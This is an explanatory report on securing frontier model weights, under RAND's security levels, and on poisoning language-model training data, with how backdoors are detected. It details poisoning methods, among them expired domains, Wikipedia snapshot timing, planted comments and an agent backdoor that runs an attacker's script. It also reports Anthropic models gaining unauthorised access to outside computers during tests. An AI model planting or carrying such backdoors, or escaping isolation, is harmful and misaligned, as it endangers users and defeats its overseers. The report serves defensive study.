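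Encrypting stored weights protects them from someone who steals a disk, but not from an intruder who also gets the key. The computer also has to decrypt the weights to use them. *Confidential computing* is meant to protect them during use by having the processor keep them in a sealed area of memory that the machine's administrator and operating system cannot read. Before the key server releases the key, the processor proves which program is running in that area, so the server can withhold the key if someone has altered the program. An approved program with a bug can still leak the weights, and some attacks infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it not ready for production.

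Because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, developers can also slow theft by limiting how fast data can leave. Over a connection that carries one gigabyte per second, a thief could copy two terabytes in 33 minutes. If hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, the same copy takes 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. That rate still allows roughly 200,000 tokens of text per second. The limit has to apply to the service's total outgoing data, because a large service runs on many machines, and a thief who could use the allowance of 100 at once would need less than six hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused almost no inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

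Isolating a model only helps if the isolation works. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models, during security tests, gained unauthorised access to other people's computers. A misconfiguration had left an outside evaluator's test environment connected to the internet. No weights were stolen, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks evaluators to verify the isolation before every test and to monitor the model's network activity during it. It also treats its own models breaking out of its systems as one of the risks its security has to address.

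People could still misuse or reproduce a model even if its weights were perfectly protected. In spring 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work, without ever having the weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, with no filter blocking dangerous biology questions.

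Rivals may also want to know how a developer trains its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that this know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND identifies 44 ways to steal it and proposes a separate set of security levels for it.

### RAND's five security levels

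A developer has to decide whom it is defending against to know how much of this to do. RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and defines a security level (SL) for each. It recommends that an organisation aiming for one level also apply all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers that the system should probably stop | Examples of measures added at this level |
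|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, compulsory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
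| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The definition of SL5 is weaker than the others because it requires only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system would stop most operations at that level. In 2024, RAND thought no one could achieve SL5.

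RAND identified 38 ways to get at the weights, from bribing staff to a military takeover, and asked experts how likely each group of attackers was to succeed. For finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in the machine-learning software, the experts' estimates, averaged and rounded, were under 20% for an amateur and over 80% for the most capable states. Strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights if an attacker bribes an administrator.

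The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A company that has installed everything on the SL4 list therefore cannot be sure of stopping a state, and the levels are most useful for comparing a company's defences with what specialists would expect.

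RAND called its lists a starting point and not a compliance regime, which left companies room to interpret them. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) is more exact, turning SL3 into 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue also behind the unfinished COSAiS overlays. The controls address 31 kinds of attack, and RAND expects an organisation to be able to adopt them in six to 12 months. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* covers defence against the most capable states.

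### What developers have reached

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities in its models, recommends security roughly in line with RAND's levels SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the ability. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), an outside assessment, found that the framework did not specify the measures for each level. Google said this was because it expected the measures to change substantially. The blog ailabwatch objects that these are only recommendations, with no way for outsiders to hold the company to them, and that SL4 would apply only once AI was doing AI research with almost no human involvement.

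In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its defences because it had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its security. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Mathur reports that by the end of November it had also built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

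In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security could not counter sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level of security, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that neither fully meets SL3. Anthropic's own admission also suggests that it falls short, because SL3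 is supposed to cover insiders. OpenAI's response does not contradict the rating; it said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

If the rating is right, two of the world's leading developers can probably resist most criminals but not a determined effort by a major state. Results for individual controls have not been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies miss SL3 because of a few minor controls or because of a weakness a thief could exploit. A reviewer could use RAND's list of 262 controls to find out.

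### What stronger protection costs

Anthropic's spring effort took about 150 product engineers away from their usual work. Some researchers moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and the company paused most new product features. In November it assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often a few months apart.

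RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it, and possibly to require changes to how companies set up data centres. At SL5, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault in a running service. Some of RAND's experts said that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. As a compromise, RAND suggests building better interfaces, so that many researchers can work with a model that very few can copy.

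A delay harms only the developer, but if a hostile state steals the weights, much of the harm may fall on other people. That gives a company reason to spend less on security than the public would want, especially if its rivals do the same. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies should be required to do more. Rosen wants the government to contribute too, by giving companies classified threat assessments and specialist expertise that they cannot get elsewhere.

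## How much poisoned data does it take to corrupt a language model?

Strangers wrote much of the text that a model learns from, and protecting the model's weights doesn't stop them from poisoning that text. The amount an attacker must control depends on what they want the model to do. In one set of experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models produce gibberish on cue. In another, researchers used roughly 500,000 to make an agent run a hostile command, and far smaller amounts hardly worked.

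### Getting text into a web crawl

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could get chosen content into a training set. The researchers studied ten image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses and found expired domains for sale on every list. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million. The researchers bought several domains from each list, served no images from them and recorded who requested the files. In six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, and a model trained on it misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

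Their second attack was on Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. Wikipedia copied articles into each snapshot in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit a page just before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer soon removed it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already exploited expired domains, and found none. The only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

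Both attacks need a source that developers are known to use. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, and nearly all the rest comes from general web crawls. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections as a way to get poisoned text into ordinary websites. They worked on saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and posted nothing on real sites. They replaced real comments with their own text and ran the pages through the tools that prepared Dolma 3.

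Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts readable text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filters for junk, language and quality then kept 5.5% of the pages that contained them. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a random page reaches the training data (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013).

At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the data. Most of those attempts would be on pages with no comment section, so an attacker who skipped them would need only about 6,300 comments. In practice it would probably take more, because only 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account, moderators delete spam, and commercial developers may filter more strictly. Advertisements would not work, because Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising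 slots and found no advertiser's text in the pages as Common Crawl saved them.

The target of 250 comes from experiments in which the attacker wrote whole documents, averaging 1,680 tokens. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words and appeared on pages that other people had written. Graf and colleagues did not test whether 250 of these comments would plant a backdoor. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When the team tried this, it worked much better against random gibberish, which survived in 1.2% of documents, than against claims that one company was better than its rival, which survived in 65.3%.

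### The 250-document result

Earlier work on pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so they seemed harder to poison under this assumption because the attacker would need more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead.

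Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and trained 72 models in total, three for each combination, from different random starting points.

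The backdoor counted as working if *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

At 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that a 600-million-parameter model would normally train on, but only 0.00016% of the 260 billion used for the largest model. The attack worked about as well even though the poisoned share fell more than twentyfold. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest dataset would have had to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 such documents.

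A likely reason is that clean text contains almost nothing about the trigger, so adding more of it teaches the model little that contradicts the poison. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example.

The percentage does matter to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares of the pretraining data and measured the models' perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the corrupted share and C and a are fitted constants. Diluting the corrupted text therefore reduces the damage. Halder and colleagues proved that if training responds smoothly to the poison, a should generally be 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. Their measured exponents were not whole numbers and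 varied with model size and training time.

Souly and colleagues also tested a subtler backdoor, in which the model switches from English to German after a trigger. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point, with between 0.1% and 5% poisoned data. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than the percentage. A model updates its weights after each batch of examples, and packing more poison into a batch made each poisoned example somewhat less effective. When the team filled whole batches with poison, the backdoor took about four batches, or 4,100 examples, so the figure of 250 does not apply to every behaviour and dataset.

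Fine-tuning took even fewer poisoned examples. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples were needed. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, it took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%.

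A formula the researchers fitted to the GPT-3.5 results implies that the largest of these datasets needs only about a sixth more poisoned data than the smallest. Training settings had a bigger effect. Dividing the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, by 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

### Does later training remove the backdoor?

An attacker usually needs the backdoor to survive whatever training follows the poisoning. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor's success rate declined slowly, and the rate of decline depended on how they had inserted the poison. In the Llama experiments, fine-tuning on clean data after the poisoning eventually brought the success rate close to zero.

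The team also imitated safety training by giving models German questions with English answers. After 100 such examples, the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo fell below 30%, and after 2,000, the rate in Pythia fell almost to zero. This test favoured the developer, because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, which a real developer would not know. Souly and colleagues did not put the 72 models they poisoned to produce gibberish through realistic post-training, so their main result shows that 250 documents can plant a backdoor during pretraining, but not that the backdoor would remain in the model released to users.

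Graf and colleagues found that post-training removed most of the bias that poisoned data had given models towards a company. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, then measured how often each model rated the answer favouring that company as more likely. With 0.1% poison, the largest model did so 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. After both were fine-tuned on clean data, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3% respectively, a gap that may be noise because the test used only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

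### Poisoning an agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) planted a harmful action in models and put them through a full post-training process. The target was a command-line agent, which carries out requests by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Since the attacker can change the script at any time, one planted command can do many kinds of harm.

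The team pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to fine-tune the models on good answers, train them on people's preferences and train them with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent will read it. The other was ordinary file paths containing a certain company's name, which would occur on that company's computers without the attacker's help. For each of about 1,000 test prompts, the researchers sampled 32 answers and checked them for the hostile command. The table gives averages over three training runs, measured after all post-training.

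| Model size | Ordinary text: at least 1 of 32 tries | Range across runs | Ordinary text: single try | Rare string: at least 1 of 32 tries | Rare string: single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting a prompt as a success if any of its 32 tries works makes sense for an attacker who can wait, but it overstates the backdoor's reliability on any single try. The tries were also far from independent, because the successes were concentrated on a minority of prompts. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance per try, about 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did with the rare string.

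The strongest backdoor, which used the ordinary-text trigger in the largest model, became more effective during post-training. Its success rate was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of post-training. Fine-tuning taught the model to act as an agent, which apparently made the backdoor usable. Ordinary tests would not have revealed it. Poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, and after post-training they almost never wrote the command without the trigger. Hu and colleagues' clean models never wrote it at all.

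The poison worked much better when documents stated the behaviour as a fact in ordinary prose than when they demonstrated it through conversations in which an agent ran the command. The table shows the results for prose. Demonstrations reached only 3.2% with the ordinary-text trigger in the largest model, and 0.0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way, but not a false belief, because nothing in the clean data corrects it. Prose is also harder to filter out than imitation conversations.

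### Number or percentage?

Although poison made up only 0.1% of these models' training data, that is still a large number of documents. Hu and colleagues equate 2,500 documents with 0.0005% of their 100 billion tokens, or about 200 tokens per document. At that length, 0.1% is roughly 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Result |
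|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 | 420,000 | Worked at every size, before post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | Hostile command, ordinary-text trigger | About 500,000 | 100 million | 92.7% of prompts at 4 billion parameters |
| Hu and colleagues | Hostile command, rare string | About 500,000 | 100 million | 10.5% of prompts at 4 billion parameters |
| Hu and colleagues | Hostile command, rare string | 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% of prompts at 4 billion parameters, single run |
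| Hu and colleagues | Hostile command, ordinary-text trigger | 250 | 50,000 | 0.0% at all three sizes, single runs |

The last row does not contradict the first, because 250 of the shorter documents contain only about an eighth as many tokens. The run with 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison because it used slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues did. The backdoor barely worked in that run, but it still had some effect, since the same tasks without the trigger never produced the command.

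A small, nearly constant number of documents is therefore enough for simple behaviours measured soon after the poisoning. Nobody has shown this for harmful actions that last through post-training. In the agent experiments, Hu and colleagues tested the largest model and the ordinary-text trigger with only 250 and about 500,000 documents, so the threshold for such actions could be anywhere in between.

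Their smaller runs also don't settle whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters for these actions. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8%, while the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens reached 0.8%, which is consistent with dilution. But the smaller model averaged only 4.0% with ten times as many poisoned documents, which also made up a higher percentage of its training data. Results varied so much between repeated runs that a single run is weak evidence.

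### Clean data can make poison stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data made a poisoning attack stronger. Clean data should make no difference if only the number of poisoned examples matters, and should weaken the attack if their percentage matters. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name and to none of the others.

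The first part of this experiment relies on a language model's ability to pick up a trait from another copy's outputs even when the trait is not visible in them. But the strengthening effect doesn't depend on this ability. In another test, Clarke and colleagues used 600 examples in which the assistant gave obsolete 19th-century names for birds. Adding 20,000 examples in which the assistant gave current bird names to users with other names raised the share of answers in a 19th-century persona from 8.1% to 71.9% when the prompt contained the trigger name.

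Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. The name and the number task always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German, and it tends to link German with the task. Clean lists show the same task without the name and without German, which leaves the name as the better predictor. A simple statistical model gives the share of the trait that the fine-tuned model will show when it sees the trigger:

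L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%. With the same clean data but only 100 poisoned examples, it is 6%, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, which was about 500 in the German experiment.

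The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. Souly and colleagues' clean fine-tuning data closely matched the poisoned data because, for every poisoned request, it included a harmful request without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse. The small number of poisoned examples they needed may partly depend on that contrast.

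A developer who trains a test model on a suspicious dataset alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing the data with good examples. It is less clear that this happens in pretraining, because Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, on two small language models. They also found that clean data began to weaken the attack once batches averaged less than one poisoned example, and poison in a web-scale dataset would usually be much rarer than that.

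### Larger models

The largest model any of these teams pretrained from scratch on poisoned data had 13 billion parameters, and the largest agent had 4 billion. Developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens. With 11 trillion tokens, the estimate in NIST's taxonomy, an attacker who needed a constant 500,000 documents would control less than 0.001% of the text. If the attacker needed 0.1% of the text instead, they would need about 55 million documents. If short comments worked as well as whole documents, which is doubtful, the attacker would need about 13 million comments in the first case and 1.4 billion in the second, at the survival rates Graf and colleagues measured.

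The evidence on how model size affects poisoning is mixed. In the agent experiments, larger models were easier to poison, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of the planted preference during fine-tuning. Both findings can be true because the behaviours were different, but neither trend can safely be extended to a model a hundred times larger. Results from small models can also understate the risk. Li and colleagues found that a backdoor meant to carry over from one language to another failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, although other researchers had reported near-perfect success in larger ones.

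Frontier post-training is also much longer and more varied than anything in these experiments. Hu and colleagues used only 200 training tasks for reinforcement learning. Many developers now add a stage of higher-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on a backdoor is unknown. The experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo used a commercial model, but the researchers supplied the fine-tuning data themselves, so they didn't test whether a stranger's web page could have the same effect.

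Finally, the planted action was always the same command, which a developer could block once someone noticed it. A coding agent that added a different, subtle security flaw to each program it worked on would be harder to catch. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned pretraining data could produce such an agent.

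## Can poisoning be found by testing the data or the finished model?

A developer can look for poison in the training data, inside the finished model, or in the model's answers to test prompts. Each approach has worked in experiments, but many of the successes relied on advantages that a real auditor may not have, such as having a clean copy of the model or knowing that a backdoor existed.

### Filtering and rewriting the data

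An anomaly filter looks for training examples that differ from the rest. Activation clustering, one such filter, records a model's internal activity on each example and looks for a small group whose activity is different. These filters have difficulty detecting poison that resembles ordinary data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the preference data used in post-training. Poisoning 0.5% of that data was enough to cause harmful behaviour, and simple anomaly detection did not stop the attack.

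Quality filters catch only the poison that looks like junk. The most effective documents that Hu and colleagues planted were written as changelogs, forum answers, manual pages and other kinds of text, so a filter had no common format to match. But they all contained the same download command, which a search for unusual strings that recur across unrelated documents might have found.

A developer who rewrites every document doesn't have to decide which ones are bad. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tests this on fine-tuning data. For each training example, the system finds similar examples in a collection of harmless ones and gives them to a language model, which writes a safe version of the original. The developer then trains only on the new versions. Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on data containing five known kinds of backdoor.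 They counted an attack as successful if a prompt containing the trigger made the model give a harmful answer when it should have refused.

| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success rate | Total running time in one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | Before fine-tuning | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting with safety instructions only | Before fine-tuning | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
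| CROW, which keeps activity consistent between layers | During fine-tuning | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens | While the model answers | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

Rewriting with harmless examples had the best average, although CleanGen did slightly better on one of the four models. Rewriting did not make the models less capable. When Halloran and Bhatt rewrote a separate, clean dataset and trained on it, average scores on seven standard benchmarks stayed the same or rose.

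Rewriting the training data also helped against poison that has no trigger and teaches a model to obey harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2.1% of such requests before poisoning and 72.0% after training on a dataset in which 2% of the examples were harmful. Rewriting that dataset before training reduced compliance to 33.4%, still about 16 times the original rate.

These were existing attacks that nobody had designed to survive rewriting. An adaptive attacker could write the poison as a plausible claim, the kind of text that mostly survived rewriting in Graf and colleagues' experiments. The rewriter is also a language model, so the attacker could try to plant instructions for it in the text. Harmful training data can also pass screening, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in a stress test that Anthropic published in October 2026.

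### What a tester measures

Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can measure the attack success rate with the trigger and the clean accuracy without it. They can also measure *near-trigger accuracy*, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. If the trigger were "blue harbour at noon", they could test prompts containing "blue harbour at night" and "green harbour at noon". If the model behaved normally on 980 of 1,000 such prompts, its near-trigger accuracy would be 98%.

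A high figure means a precise backdoor, which is harder to find by accident. Many planted backdoors are not precise. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful responses, and that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker can train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

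An auditor does not know the trigger or even whether there is one. The auditor can therefore measure only the model's accuracy on clean inputs, which a competent attacker will have kept normal.

The tester can still send a large number of varied prompts and hope that some contain the trigger. Let *q* be the fraction of test prompts that contain it, and *a* the probability that the backdoor then works. One prompt reveals the backdoor with probability *qa*, so the chance that *n* independent prompts all miss it is

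(1 − *qa*)ⁿ

If one prompt in a million contains the backdoor's trigger, and the trigger works 90% of the time, a test of 100,000 prompts has about a 91% chance of missing the backdoor. The tester would need about 3.3 million prompts to reduce that chance to 5%, and would have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared. A service that answered a billion prompts of the same kind would produce the behaviour about 900 times, and an attacker who knows the trigger could usually produce it with a single prompt.

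A backdoor is easier to find if it also responds to near matches of its trigger. Suppose another one in 10,000 prompts contains a near match that activates the backdoor 10% of the time. The chance of missing the backdoor with 100,000 prompts then falls from 91% to about 34%. But if the trigger is a rare string of five tokens, random prompts will practically never contain it, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token strings. Auditors therefore need methods that narrow the search.

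### TrojAI

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop methods for detecting poisoning. It focused on finished models because organisations often get models from others and cannot inspect the training data.

For each round of tests, NIST trained a set of clean and backdoored models, released some for the research teams to practise on and kept the rest on its own servers. The teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, which NIST ran on the hidden models without an internet connection. A detector had to give the probability that each model contained a backdoor. The rounds began with image classifiers and reached large language models in 2024.

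The main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

Two approaches did well. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but Reese and colleagues found that it was much less effective on large models. *Trigger inversion* adjusts an input until it forces the same wrong output in many cases. If a very small change is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. Detectors of this kind reached an AUC of 0.91 in the first image round and 0.92 to 0.95 in several text rounds. Four teams scored a perfect 1.00 in the language-model round of April 2024.

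One of the perfect detectors, BAIT, searches for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence has learned the order of its words, so the first word tends to produce the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence. Its developers also tested it on models outside the programme, including three OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. Across 125 language models, its average AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods.

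The conditions of the language-model round favoured the detectors. NIST had made all the models by fine-tuning, and a detector that can compare a model with its public original has an easier job. The poisoned models in BAIT's round had random phrases as triggers and fixed sentences as outputs. NIST also admitted a model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the four perfect detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. (In an earlier round on answering questions, weaker backdoors had cost most detectors less than 0.05 of AUC.)

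False alarms were a persistent problem. Clean models can learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an input that exploits such a shortcut looks much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these flaws "natural Trojans". Detectors also tended to overfit to the models they were developed on, and a detector that worked on images usually needed substantial changes to work on text.

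Despite the perfect scores, the final report describes language models as a "security crisis" and says that triggers based on abstract concepts and conversational context make traditional detection methods obsolete. The programme did not cover agents, advanced reasoning models or models with more than about 7 billion parameters. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model also remained an unsolved problem, so a developer who finds one may have to discard the model or accept that some of the backdoor could remain.

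### The 2024 competition

A competition held with a 2024 machine-learning security conference set a narrower task. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers poisoned the post-training of five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Each copy stopped refusing harmful requests when a secret string, or trigger, was added to them. Contestants knew that every model had this backdoor and had to find the triggers, submitting a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. A separate model scored the resulting answers, with lower scores for more harmful ones, and the organisers added up the average scores for the five copies. The total was 12.0 without triggers and −37.7 with the planted ones.

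Of the 12 valid entries, the winner scored −33.4 and the runner-up −29.7. The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. The incomplete version was almost as effective as the original.

Both top teams compared the models with one another. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, and training on a trigger changes the numbers for its tokens. The five models had the same origin but different triggers, so the tokens whose numbers differed most between models were good candidates for the triggers. The winners used this to cut the search from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real auditor is unlikely to have several related models to compare. They also used a poisoning rate of 25% to make the backdoors strong, and gave contestants hints about what the triggers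 looked like.

For one model, the winners found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger and worked better. An auditor who finds a string that disables a model's refusals has therefore found a weakness, but not necessarily the backdoor.

### Reconstructing triggers since then

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed some of that help. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The tester has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but does not know whether the model is poisoned and has no training data or clean copy to compare it with.

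Three methods that use the model's gradients to improve a prompt step by step found general jailbreaks but never a trigger. A much simpler method put each of about 24,000 tokens into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. However, Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the list of candidates and inserted each candidate at the position used in training. This search requires about 3.6 million answers from the model. Testing every ordered pair of tokens would require 24,000 times as many, and a trigger such as a writing style would not appear in any list of tokens.

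Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also found that some poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which could alert an auditor even if they never find the trigger.

Models memorise some of their training text, including poison, so Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner can search for triggers without a list of possible ones. It gets the model to reproduce memorised passages, looks for strings that recur in them and tests which ones change the model's output and internal activity as a trigger would. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner also reconstructed working triggers for most of the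 six models trained to write insecure code.

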